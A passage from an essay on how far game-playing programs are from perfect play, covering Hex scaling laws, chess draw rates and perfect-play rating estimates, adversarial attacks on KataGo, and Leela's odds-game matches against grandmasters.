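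Arimaa is an imperfect test, because few programmers worked on it compared with chess or Go. The human players also had little more than ten years to learn the game, whereas chess players could draw on centuries of experience. The Arimaa players' defeat is therefore weaker evidence than Kasparov's of how far programs were from perfect play.

### The same game on boards of different sizes

Chess and Go differ in their rules as well as their size. Hex allows a fairer comparison because its rules are the same on a board of any size. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides.

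John Nash proved in 1949 that the first player can always win at Hex. The game cannot end in a draw, so one player must have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy, because an extra stone never hurts its owner. Both players could then force a win, which is impossible. The proof holds for every board size but doesn't show where to play. Researchers have found winning strategies for boards up to nine by nine, and for one opening on the ten-by-ten board.

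Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on Hex boards from three by three to nine by nine. He saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training and played them against one another, with 64 searches per move. He also played the best ones against MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, and set perfect play at a rating of zero.

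Over most of the range, a tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, regardless of board size. Doubling the compute therefore added about 150 points, which means an expected score of 70%, or what Jones describes as roughly two wins in three. The compute needed to reach perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column.

Training compute rises steeply with board size, but much more slowly than the number of positions. Going from an eight-by-eight to a nine-by-nine board adds 17 cells, each of which can be empty or hold a stone of either colour. This multiplies the number of possible arrangements by 3¹⁷, or about 129 million, while training compute rises only sevenfold. From the smallest board to the largest, compute rises by a factor of about 118,000 and the number of arrangements by about 10³⁴. The networks must have learned patterns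 that apply to huge numbers of positions. However, they only had to play as well as MoHex in the games they played, and they did not prove anything about positions they never reached.

Jones also reports that the rating gap between random and perfect play widens by 500 points with each step in board size. The paper's fitted values give 270 points per step, so the gap clearly grows, but how fast it grows is uncertain.

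On the nine-by-nine board, Jones found that a program trained with ten times as much computing needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well. If one network needs 150 searches per move, a network with ten times the training would need about ten. Training can replace no more search once the program is down to a single search. Jones was surprised that training could replace search with so little extra computing, because search only has to improve the choice in one position, while training has to improve it in every position the program may meet.

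*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) later fitted a curve to some of Jones's results for different amounts of search, and the curve accurately predicted the rest. This supports his finding that strength changes smoothly with search, but the evidence comes from the same experiment.

### Does the pattern hold in other games?

Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and Pentago. As *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) summarises their results, strength rose predictably with training computing in both games, and also with the size of the network. They stated strength as a number γ for each player, defined so that player A beats player B with probability

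γ(A) / (γ(A) + γ(B))

An Elo rating is 400 times the logarithm of γ, plus a constant. If every tenfold increase in computing adds the same number of Elo points, γ must grow as a fixed power of computing. For Jones's 500 points, that power is 500/400, or 1.25. Doubling the computing then multiplies γ by 2^1.25, or about 2.4, which again gives a 70% chance of winning.

Researchers can use these laws to choose the best network size for a given budget, but the laws do not hold everywhere. Neumann and Gros later found games in which networks beyond a certain size played worse. This tended to happen when positions from the end of the game were unusually common in the training data, and the larger networks seemed to improve on those at the expense of more important early positions. Hex, Connect Four and Pentago also provide little evidence about games such as chess, where pieces move and are captured,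 because in all three the players fill a board to complete a line or a connection.

### What size leaves out

If the number of legal moves decided when search works, programs should have beaten the best human players in order of branching, and given up alpha-beta search at some point along the way. They did neither:

| Game | Average moves per turn | Programs overtook top players | Kind of search |
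|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 3 | 1994, when Tinsley withdrew | Alpha-beta |
| Othello | 10 | 1997 | Alpha-beta |
| Chess | 35 | 1997 | Alpha-beta |
| Shogi | about 90 | 2017 | Alpha-beta |
| Go | 250 | 2016 | Monte Carlo |
| Arimaa | about 17,000 | 2015 | Alpha-beta |

Hex is another exception. On the eleven-by-eleven board its game tree is about 10⁹⁸, smaller than that of chess, but Jones notes that programs surpassed people on large Hex boards only in 2020. As in Go, counting pieces does not show who is ahead. Far fewer people worked on Hex than on chess, so the late date may partly reflect a lack of effort.

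The difficulty of judging a position explains several of these cases better than the size of the game does. Chess, shogi and Arimaa all have pieces of different strengths, and losing a strong piece usually matters, so even a crude evaluation function can usefully guide alpha-beta search. Go and Hex have no comparable feature, and programs became strong at them only once they could judge positions through sampling or learning.

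The density of traps also affects which kind of search works. Full-width search suits chess, where traps are common, while sampling works better in Go, where they are rarer. A good learned policy reduces this difference, so AlphaZero could use one method for chess, shogi and Go, even though their game trees differ in size by a factor of more than 10²³⁰.

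## How large can a better player's advantage become?

Tic-tac-toe is a draw if neither player makes a mistake, and most children learn to avoid mistakes after a few games. Even an opponent with unlimited computing power would draw every game against a careful ten-year-old.

A good tic-tac-toe player can still beat people who have not learned the game, and some openings are better for this than others. If X starts in a corner, O must answer in the centre to hold the draw. If X starts in the centre, O can hold the draw by answering in any of the four corners. Both openings are perfect play, because neither gives away the draw. But an opponent who answers at random reaches a lost position seven times out of eight after the corner opening, and only half the time after the centre opening.

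In any game that is a draw with perfect play, the better player can win only if the opponent makes a move that turns a drawn position into a lost one. Skill helps a player avoid such mistakes and set problems that lead the opponent into them, but extra skill doesn't improve the result against an opponent who makes none.

Most experts believe that perfect play in chess also leads to a draw. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, wrote that with proper play "the legitimate issue of a game ought to be a draw". The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that 75% of the games in his 1886 title match had a winner, compared with fewer than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. Nobody has proved that chess is a draw, and *The future of chess*, an article in a computer games journal, still lists the result of perfect play as an open question.

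### How often the strongest players draw

According to the Stockfish team's FAQ, top programs of similar strength draw nearly 100% of their games from balanced openings, especially with more time and faster hardware. Uski's *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2* reports a small test from November 2025 in which Stockfish 17.1 played a newer development version from the normal starting position. With one minute each and 0.6 seconds extra per move, 98 of 100 games were draws, and with twice as much time, all 100 were draws.

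Uski declared chess solved, but other forum members disputed this. A run of 100 draws is compatible with a true rate of decisive games of up to about 3%. The two programs were also versions of the same program, so neither was likely to exploit a weakness they shared.

Results are similar in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and, in recent world championships, could use any program they liked. The table shows the share of draws in some of the finals, mostly from the statistics of CCLA, the American correspondence chess league.

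| Final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 26% |
| 5th | 1965–1968 | 37% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 74% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 93% |

The last two figures understate how hard it has become to win. In the 32nd final, one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, according to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. The other players drew 116 of their 120 games against each other. In the 33rd, nobody won a game through better play. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) recorded 126 draws and 10 wins, all 10 after one player died. The ten recipients of those wins shared the title. In August 2026 Tani reported that 54% of the games in the next final had finished, all as draws.

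These results do not rule out losing errors, because a game can stay level if both sides miss the same thing. In the 32nd final, 77 of the 119 draws were agreed by the players. Jon Edwards, who won that final with two wins and 14 draws, thought that people could still add something. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he wrote that programs fall short in positions that need long-term planning within a fixed structure, and that he had directed such play himself and used computers to check it. But if players in the 33rd final had similar ideas, those ideas did not win any games.

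### What draws do to a rating lead

A high draw rate limits how many Elo points a better player can gain. If a share d of the games are draws and the better player wins all the others, the score is 1 − d/2 and the rating lead is

400 · log₁₀((2 − d) / d)

| Games drawn | Score if the better player wins all the others | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 80% | 60% | 70 |
| 90% | 55% | 35 |
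| 98% | 51% | 7 |

A lead of seven points normally means that two players are about equally good. Here it belongs to a player who never loses.

The Stockfish team gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner is clearly the better program but leads by only 60 Elo points. Counting only the 21 decisive games would raise the lead to 391 points. Some programmers rate engines this way. In the forum thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on Komodo, said that gains measured this way do not shrink as programs get more time. This fits the Houdini results, where the side with more search kept winning about four games for each one it lost while its Elo gain fell.

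Another way to reduce draws is to start games from lopsided openings, as TCEC does. Its organisers warn that a 100-game final with 95 draws could be decided mostly by luck, with the champion winning three games and losing two. Traditional programs put White 0.15 to 0.20 pawns ahead at the start of a normal game, while some openings in the finals give one side an advantage of more than a full pawn. The organisers said they aimed to keep draws in the final between 65 and 80%.

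The choice of openings can change the apparent size of a program's lead. My TCEC Experience's *Season 20 superfinal statistics* (2021) reports that 78% of games were drawn in the final, which Stockfish won 53–47 against Leela, so Stockfish won 14 games and lost 8. In the 2026 final against Reckless, it won 41 and lost 23. Its leads were equivalent to 21 and 63 Elo points, but in both finals it won about 1.8 games for each loss. Much of the larger lead may therefore come from openings that produced more decisive games. However, the opponents were different. A very one-sided opening can also hide a difference in skill, because both programs win with the favoured side.

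Correspondence players have begun to try such openings too. *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025) quotes one participant who was pleased to be in a new tournament where 99% of the games would not be draws.

Changing the rules might also help, but small changes probably wouldn't be enough. In *Chess is a Draw*, Kaufman considered making stalemate a loss for the player with no legal move, and making a player who has only a king left lose at once. He thought chess would still clearly be a draw with good play. A player who is behind in chess can often still draw, which leaves a lot of room for mistakes that don't change the result.

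### How highly would a perfect player be rated?

If chess is a draw, a perfect player's rating can rise only so far above anyone else's, because even someone who moves at random would draw occasionally. Suppose every position has 35 legal moves, only one of them holds the draw, and the game lasts 40 moves. A random player would find all 40 moves about once in 6 × 10⁶¹ games, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 25,000 points in the rating formula. This limit is far too high to be useful, so people have tried to estimate a perfect player's rating from real games.

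Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, suggested in *Chess Knightmare and Turing's Dream* (2012) that perfect play might be rated as low as 3600. He argued that if Viswanathan Anand, then world champion, could draw two games in a hundred against a perfect player, that player's rating would never rise above 3500. Two draws are worth one point from 100 games. The formula used here converts that score to a gap of 798 points, which puts the limit closer to 3600. FIDE's conversion table uses a slightly different curve and gives 677 points, which agrees better with Regan's limit of 3500. His estimate depends on the assumption that Anand would get those two draws, which nobody can test.

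For his main evidence, Regan measured how far players' moves fell short of a strong program's choices, related this to their ratings, and extended the line to the rating at which the errors would disappear. In *Truth From Zero* (2017), he kept his estimate of 3500 to 3600 after AlphaZero's first match but acknowledged that many people thought it low. The best human players are about 700 points below that range, so the line extends well beyond the human data. In his later University at Buffalo seminar notes, he asks the more modest question of where he can no longer use his measurements to tell players apart.

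Estimates based on programs are higher. A contributor to the forum thread *Perfect play* looked at how often programs rated within 20 points of each other drew, and extended the trend to estimate that they would draw every game at a rating of about 4400. Such programs could still share weaknesses that a better player would exploit. Another contributor called the idea that perfection was only some 500 points away "very funny" and suggested 2,000 to 3,000 points instead.

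According to *Something Hikaru Said*, Laskos added up Houdini's gains from all further doublings of search, as described earlier, and got a rating of 4877 on the CCRL list for the perfect player. In experiments published in 2013, Diogo Ferreira estimated that an older version of Houdini had a rating of 2894 at a depth of 20 plies and gained about 66 points for each extra ply. If that rate held, a search of 80 plies would be rated about 6900, much higher than Laskos's figure. But Heinz found that the gain per ply falls with depth, so assuming a constant rate is almost certainly wrong.

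These figures mean little without the name of the rating list they come from. Blass noted in *Chess is a Draw* (2024) that the top program was rated above 3800 on CCRL's list for fast games and below 3650 on its list for slower ones. He did not believe the program was that much stronger in fast games.

Perfect players could also have different ratings. One might choose any move that keeps the draw, including moves that are easy to answer. A contributor to *Perfect play* argued that Stockfish could probably draw most games against such a player. Another could choose, from the same safe moves, the ones most likely to confuse Stockfish, just as X should start in a corner against a beginner at tic-tac-toe. Game theorists distinguish equilibrium play, which assumes that the opponent will reply perfectly, from exploitative play, which targets the mistakes a particular kind of opponent makes. The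 second perfect player combines the two and would have a higher rating.

Human champions may differ in a similar way. Ismail (2022), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, used programs to estimate how many points players lost through errors. In world championship games, Carlsen lost 0.41 points per game, Anand 0.40 and Steinitz 1.3. Carlsen scored better than Anand on a broader measure that also counts results, which Ismail takes as a sign that Carlsen's style draws more mistakes from opponents. The average loss of 0.4 points shows that even champions leave a stronger player plenty of chances, though the figure is approximate because the programs that evaluate the moves are imperfect. The best engines had negative losses, which means that they sometimes played better than the program evaluating them.

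### How much room do other games leave for skill?

One way to compare games is to count levels of skill, where players at each level score 75% against those one level below. In chess, such a step is 191 Elo points, so about 13 steps separate a beginner rated about 400 from Carlsen at his peak of 2882. In the early 1990s, Bill Robertie, a former world backgammon champion, made a similar count for several games and gave chess 14 levels, checkers 8 and Go 40.

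The figure of 40 for Go is close to the number of traditional ranks, but one rank does not always mean a score of 75%. Under the formula the European Go Federation adopted in 2021, a player one rank above the opponent scores about 55% among weak players and 75% among the strongest amateurs. The 26 steps from 20 kyu, a weak club player, to 7 dan, the top amateur rank, amount to only about 11 levels. Beginners and top professionals would add several more, but the total would still be far below 40. Go has roughly 10¹²⁶ times as many positions as chess, yet the range of human skill seems similar in the two games.

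The range also depends on who plays. A game with many casual players and a few full-time professionals will show a wider spread than one that only enthusiasts take up. Jones's experiments with Hex avoid this problem because he used the same rules and the same kind of program throughout, and he found that the gap between random and perfect play was wider on larger boards. A larger version of a game therefore probably leaves more room for skill, but comparing the sizes of two different games does not reliably show which has the wider spread.

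Whether a game allows draws may matter more. Go normally gives White six and a half or seven and a half points for moving second, so one side must win. A player in a theoretically lost position can still win if the opponent makes a mistake, but cannot play safe for a draw. AlphaGo Zero won all 100 of its games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. AlphaZero was also a great advance for chess programs, but it drew 839 of its 1,000 games against Stockfish.

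Chance also limits a better player's advantage. In *Measuring Skill and Chance in Games* (2020), Peter Duersch, Marco Lambrecht and Jörg Oechssler fitted Elo ratings to large sets of results from two-player games, including chess, poker and backgammon. Ratings spread out when skill decides most games, but stay close together when luck does, because the best players then cannot win much more often than anyone else.

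Duersch and colleagues compared poker and other popular online games with an artificial version of chess in which coin flips replace some of the results. In ordinary chess, a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score 91%. If coin flips decide half the games, the expected score falls to about 70%, equivalent to a lead of 151 points. If they decide three quarters, it falls to 60%, or 72 points. Duersch and colleagues found that poker involved about as much skill as chess with three quarters of the games decided by coin flips. By their standard, poker and most of the other games depended mainly on chance.

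That conclusion applies to a single game. A player who wins 60% of the time has about a 97% chance of winning more than half of 100 games, so luck matters less the more games two people play. More games do not help against someone who can always draw, so the perfect player and the careful ten-year-old will still be level after 1,000 games of tic-tac-toe.

### How long programs took to pass people

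The wide range of human skill in chess affects how quickly programs could cross it. Yudkowsky has argued that the difference between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny compared with that between a mouse and a chimpanzee, so AI might go from an ordinary person's level to Einstein's very quickly. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* compares this argument with historical data collected by the researcher Katja Grace, in which chess programs took about fifty years to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best.

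The rate of improvement in hippke's comparison fits this quite well. Rebel on a 1994 Pentium and Stockfish on a 2021 server were 1,215 points apart, an average gain of 45 points per year. At that rate, crossing a range of 2,500 points would take about 55 years.

Go programs improved gradually for a long time and then suddenly. In 1997 the program Handtalk won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. In September 2015 no program had publicly beaten a professional in an even game, and six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

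Computers took fifty years to cross the range of human skill in chess. Slate Star Codex considers the explanation that the worst human players play almost as badly as possible, in which case the human range would cover most of the scale below the champions. People also had to invent the methods and build the computers during those years. Once they had, AlphaZero went from random play to beyond Stockfish's level in about four hours of training, so the fifty years do not measure how hard the human range is to cross with a good method.

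### Superhuman programs that lose to amateurs

A program can beat the best human players and still play badly in some positions. KataGo, a leading Go program by David Wu, is a clear example. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level.

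Human amateurs could beat the attacking program, which was not good at Go in general. It beat KataGo by letting KataGo surround one of the attacker's groups with a ring of stones, and then surrounding the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe and did not defend it until it was too late. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. Elo gives each player a single rating, so it cannot predict all four results.

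More search was not a practical defence, since KataGo still lost about 72% of the games with 10 million searches per move. As with fortresses in chess, looking further ahead did little to correct the misjudgement. The method was also simple enough for a person to learn. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without using a computer during play.

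KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Pelrine and colleagues tested that defence and two others: repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of network. The defences helped against some known attacks, but newly trained attackers won roughly 80 to 90% of their games against each of the three. Most of these attackers used another version of the ring.

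Unlike a normal opponent, the attackers could practise against an unchanging copy of KataGo for millions of games. Someone who played it for the first time, without knowing about the ring, would almost certainly lose. But a perfect player would have no such weakness for practice to uncover, so KataGo must still be some way from perfect play, even though its results against ordinary opponents show little sign of this.

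## How much material can a stronger player give away?

A rating lead shows how often the better player wins from an equal start. Odds games measure the same advantage in pieces. If the stronger player starts without a knight and the two players then score about 50% each, the missing knight offsets the difference in skill.

titotal's father, a strong tournament player, used to start without his queen so that a child had some chance of beating him. In 2023 titotal did the same thing with Stockfish 14, to find out how large a head start an ordinary player needs against a program far stronger than any human.

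### titotal's games against Stockfish

titotal, who has a rating of about 1100, removed pieces from Stockfish's side in the Lichess board editor and played against the strongest setting, which gives the program one second per move. With an extra queen, he won nine games out of ten. When Stockfish started without its bishops, each side won two games. When it started without a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before he managed a draw, and he needed some 30 more for his first win. He also tried a few games at knight odds and lost them all.

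He tried to avoid blunders and traded pieces whenever he could. By the usual values, an extra queen gives a player 39 points of material against 30, which is 30% more. Once all the bishops and knights have gone, the count is 27 against 18, or 50% more, and Stockfish has few pieces left to set traps with. Rook odds were much harder because a rook does little in its corner until late in the game. By the time titotal's extra rook came into play, Stockfish had usually won back much of the material.

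titotal converted each result into the rating that a player would need to do as well from the normal starting position. The table checks his figures, using 3549 for Stockfish as he did.

| Odds | Result | titotal's figure | Recalculated | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 9 wins, 1 loss | about 3900 | 3931 | 3590 to 4590 |
| Two bishops | 2 wins, 2 losses | about 3549 | 3549 | 3090 to 4010 |
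| Rook | 1 win in about 50 games | about 2750 | 2873 | 2230 to 3180 |

The figure for rook odds is too low, because a player rated 2750 would score about 1% against Stockfish and titotal scored 2%. Counting his draw as well would raise the recalculated figure to 2945.

Four games are far too few to establish that giving away a pair of bishops makes the two sides equal. At rook odds, titotal also stopped playing soon after he won, which tends to inflate a win rate. The result at queen odds is fairly solid, because a player with an even chance in each game would win nine or more out of ten only about 1% of the time.

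### Why Stockfish is bad at giving odds

Readers of titotal's essay objected that Stockfish plays odds games much worse than a program of its strength could. It chooses moves assuming that the opponent will reply perfectly, and its developers tune it in games where both sides start with all their pieces. titotal had partly anticipated this objection, suggesting that a grandmaster might do better than a program because a person can pick traps that a particular opponent is likely to miss. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, once played a series of fast games on chess.com in which he gave up his queen early every time, and he still reached a rating of about 2500.

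Deciding whether to trade pieces when behind shows the difference between equilibrium and exploitative play. In an invented example, a program is playing without its queen, and the opponent offers to exchange rooks. If the program accepts, the position becomes simple and the program's expected score is 6%, whatever the opponent plays next. If it declines, its expected score is 2% after the opponent's one strong reply and 40% after any other.

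An equilibrium player assumes the opponent will find the strong reply and accepts the trade, because accepting is then worth 6% and declining 2%. An exploitative player considers how often this kind of opponent finds that reply. If a club player finds it 70% of the time, declining is worth 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 40%, or 13.4%, more than twice as much as accepting. Declining is better unless the opponent finds the reply at least nine times out of ten.

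When a program has no queen, its position is almost certainly lost, so every move has the same game-theoretic value and equilibrium play gives no guidance. Stockfish therefore relies on its evaluation function. Once it finds a forced checkmate against itself, it plays the line that delays mate longest, even if a shorter line would be harder for a person to find.

Avoiding even trades also makes sense against computer opponents. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, argued that being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is. He said versions of Leela built for odds games did far better than normal programs when giving odds to bots that imitate human play. He expected a smaller but still clear advantage against traditional programs.

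### How Leela's odds versions work

The Leela Chess Zero project offers these odds versions to anyone on Lichess, and Kaufman runs them on his home computers. The first versions used normal Leela networks with a setting called contempt, which adjusts the network's predicted chances of a win, draw and loss for an opponent weaker by a chosen amount. This makes Leela more likely to enter complicated positions.

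According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, contempt was mainly meant to help Leela play reasonable openings and avoid forced exchanges. It worked less well as the developers removed more material. Without bishops, Leela seemed to evaluate positions as though it still had them, and neglected the pawn weaknesses caused by their absence. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese news report, says that Leela lost a knight-odds match to the grandmaster David Navara 7–3 in March 2024, before its developers adapted it to odds games. An adapted version later beat another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, 9½–4½.

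The developers then adapted existing Leela networks to odds games by training them further on knight-odds games between the contempt version and a program that imitates strong human players (Marcogio9, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, 2024). A network trained this way can learn which positions such players tend to misplay. It also needs fewer searches to find a reasonable move.

Beyond a certain point, more search made Leela worse at odds games. As visits add up, the value from Monte Carlo tree search approaches the minimax value, which is based on perfect play by the opponent, so Leela starts to play like a normal program. To prevent this, the developers limited it to about 800 visits per move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds.

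Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, solved the problem by treating the two players differently within the search:

1. When it is Leela's turn in the search tree, the program uses the normal selection formula.
2. When it is the opponent's turn, the program also uses the normal formula, but only until the position has had a fixed number of visits.
3. It then records what share of those visits each reply received, and stops updating the shares.
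4. On every later visit, it picks the opponent's reply at random in proportion to the recorded shares, however good or bad the replies turn out to be.

Suppose the fixed number is 50 in the rook-exchange example, and the strong reply has received 35 of the first 50 visits. From then on, the search picks that reply 70% of the time, so it values declining the exchange at about 13%. A normal search would keep moving visits to the strong reply until the value fell close to 2%, and would then accept the exchange. The recorded shares roughly model an opponent who sees only what a short search would find. Leela still uses the full search for its own moves.

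Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Searches per move | Wins with normal search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

If these percentages are treated as scores, search-contempt added about 160 Elo points at 800 searches. Joshi reports a gain of about 150 points against people online, so the improvement seems to carry over to human opponents.

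Leela's odds versions still do not adapt to the individual player. They play as if every opponent were strong enough to score 50% at the given odds. If the opening goes badly, they often allow an early draw by repetition, even against a weaker player they would probably have beaten.

### Results against strong players

The table lists some of the main matches. A time limit of 3+2 means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move. Leela itself usually moved within a second or two.

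| Date | Opponent | Odds | Opponent's time | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15+10 | 15–3 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60+30 | 3½–4½ |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3+2 | 8½–½ |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3+2 | 14–2 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 9½–4½ |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90+30 | 22–9 |
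| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for a knight | 3+1 | 14–20 |

Lenderman's match was unofficial. Marcogio9 reports that Komodo Dragon, another strong program, had earlier played three knight-odds matches against grandmasters at the same time limit, winning 3 games, drawing 8 and losing 10.

Benjamin, a former US champion, was 60 and rated 2473. According to VnExpress, he won the first two games by reaching closed positions with symmetrical pawns, which have long been difficult for chess programs. After the third game, Kaufman raised Leela's limit from 20,000 to 30,000 searches per move, and Leela then won one game and drew four. Kaufman admitted that the improvement could be a coincidence.

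Benjamin's result was unusual. In the same forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, Blass (2025) noted that one international master (IM, the title below grandmaster) had lost 169 of his last 177 games at knight odds, most of them played with three minutes per player plus two seconds a move. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, reported that other players in the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 blitz games against the version Nakamura faced, and had won none.

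The best evidence from slow games comes from a tournament described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*. The players met at a chess club and mostly used real boards, which left little opportunity to cheat, and prize money for wins and draws gave them a reason to try hard. Leela played up to 12 games at once at blitz speed on a home computer. At rook odds it won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166. That amounts to a rating of 2321, with an error margin from roughly 2220 to 2460. Most of the players were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often stronger than their ratings, so the true figure may be higher.

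Lichess gives each player an accuracy score by comparing their moves with Stockfish's. Nobody in Jerusalem beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90 to 92%. Leela usually won by keeping the position complicated and gradually reducing its disadvantage until an error made the game close. It seldom won because of one obvious blunder.

The queen-for-knight challenge used a larger handicap and much faster games. Leela started without its queen and the human player without a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, most of whom had three minutes per game. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move.

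Several grandmasters still failed to win the prize. Only Xiong finished ahead, by 20 to 14, after losing more than he won on his first day. He said that practising against Leela's queen-odds version had helped. The next best player, the IM Felix Xie, lost 32–25. Xiong's margin was small enough to be partly luck, especially since many players tried, but no other grandmaster came close to an even score.

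In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Whittington (2026) objected that fast games prove little because people overlook simple things with only seconds to think, and he asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman replied that few titled players would play such long games for a small prize, and that cheating was harder to detect in them. He accepted that Leela's performance would be several hundred points lower with long time limits, and added that at full queen odds Leela usually needs its opponent to make a fairly obvious blunder to win. Whittington's objection applies much less to Jerusalem, where the players had an hour and a half each.

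A second challenge, in which Leela starts without both knights, began on 21 March 2026. Leela Chess Zero's announcement gives only the terms. Each side has three minutes with no extra seconds, and the first person to reach an overall plus score that includes at least ten wins gets $300. Kaufman thought winning the prize would probably take a player of Xiong's strength.

### Thinking time, the player and the piece

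The break-even point is the rating at which a human player would score 50% at given odds. These estimates come from the Leela project and its results:

| Odds | Human player's time | Break-even FIDE rating |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 90+30 | about 2600 |
| Rook | 90+30 | about 2400 |
| Two knights | 90+30 | about 2000 |
| Rook | 3+2 | about 2900 |
| Queen for a knight | 3+1 | about 2600 |
| Queen | Blitz | close to IM level |

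The knight and two-knight estimates for slow games are especially uncertain, because the Jerusalem games included only two at knight odds and five at two-knight odds. Leela's performance rating in those five games was only about 1740. The project raised its estimate to 2000 because three of the games were against young players who were probably underrated, and one ended in a draw when the computer crashed.

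Thinking time makes the largest difference. In blitz games at rook odds, Leela scored 75% against world top-50 players with an average rating of 2714, a performance rating of 2909. That is nearly 600 points above its 2321 in Jerusalem, whereas the normal gap between blitz and slow chess is around 500. The Leela project concluded that odds make thinking time even more important, but this is doubtful, because the gap is 492 points when measured against Leela's performance of 2417 against titled players in Jerusalem.

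The same effect explains how Benjamin could win a match at knight odds while Caruana, then second in the world, scored half a point in nine games. Over a 40-move game, Benjamin had about 18 times as long to think as Caruana. In the queen-for-knight challenge, even one extra second per move helped a great deal, because players needed more than 70 moves on average to beat Leela. Kaufman thought Nakamura would be about level with Leela at knight odds if he had ten minutes plus five seconds per move.

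The effect of a player's own strength is less clear. titotal thought that a handicap is worth more to a better player, who knows how to use it. The Jerusalem results do not clearly support this. Judging by the published averages, the titled players there were rated about 270 points higher than the others. They scored 32% at rook odds, while the others scored 25%. Given the others' score and the rating gap, the normal Elo formula predicts about 61% for the titled players. Underrated juniors and the early draws that weaker players accepted could account for much of the shortfall, and 31 games are too few to settle the question.

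The usual piece values can misstate the size of a handicap because they describe endgames better than the starting position, where the rooks are shut in. The Leela developers gave a knight 3.0 points, a rook 4.6, a pair of bishops 7.0 and a queen 9.0, and estimated that each point was worth about 70 Elo. After Jerusalem, the project put a knight at 3, a rook at about 4 and a queen at about 8, relative to a missing pawn in front of the king's bishop.

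These revised values help explain titotal's results. By the usual count, a pair of bishops is worth one point more than a rook, but the developers' first estimates put the difference at 2.4 points. The revised values also fit Nakamura's matches. He scored 12.5% at knight odds and 32% at rook odds, a difference of about 210 Elo points. Some of that came from playing White in eight of the 14 rook-odds games, since the developers estimate that White is worth about 100 Elo points in odds chess. That leaves roughly 150 points for having an extra rook instead of an extra knight, though 30 games are too few for a precise estimate.

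### Handicap stones in Go

Go's handicap system changes the game much less than removing pieces does in chess. The weaker player places extra stones on the board before the game starts, traditionally one for each rank of difference, up to nine. Players can make finer adjustments by changing the points White receives for moving second. In chess, even the smallest common piece handicap removes a knight, which affects the openings, the pawn structure and how the pieces work together.

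Go programs had a similar problem with uneven games. AlphaGo tried to maximize its chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so a program of this kind has little basis for choosing a move when they all look lost. KataGo also predicts the final score, so it can favor moves that gradually reduce its deficit.

KataGo's developers start some of its training games with handicap stones. In others, they let one side search up to eight times as much as the other and give both sides this information. The side that searches more learns to seek positions in which a shallower search goes wrong, while the other learns to keep the game simple. Both sides use the same network, so if one finds a trap that works too well, the other learns to avoid it. This should favour general methods of using an advantage over tricks that work only against one opponent. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, describes this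 as a relatively minor part of its training.

Leela's odds networks instead learned from games against a program that imitates people, so they had more opportunity to learn which mistakes people in particular make. Nobody has used both methods in the same game, so it is unclear which works better.

There is little evidence on how many stones the best Go programs can give the best players. In January 2018 a Chinese program called Fine Art gave Ke Jie two stones and won, but that was a single game. One KataGo user estimated, from personal impression rather than a match, that KataGo running on an ordinary computer could give the world's best players three or four stones and have an even game.

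### What remains of titotal's conclusion

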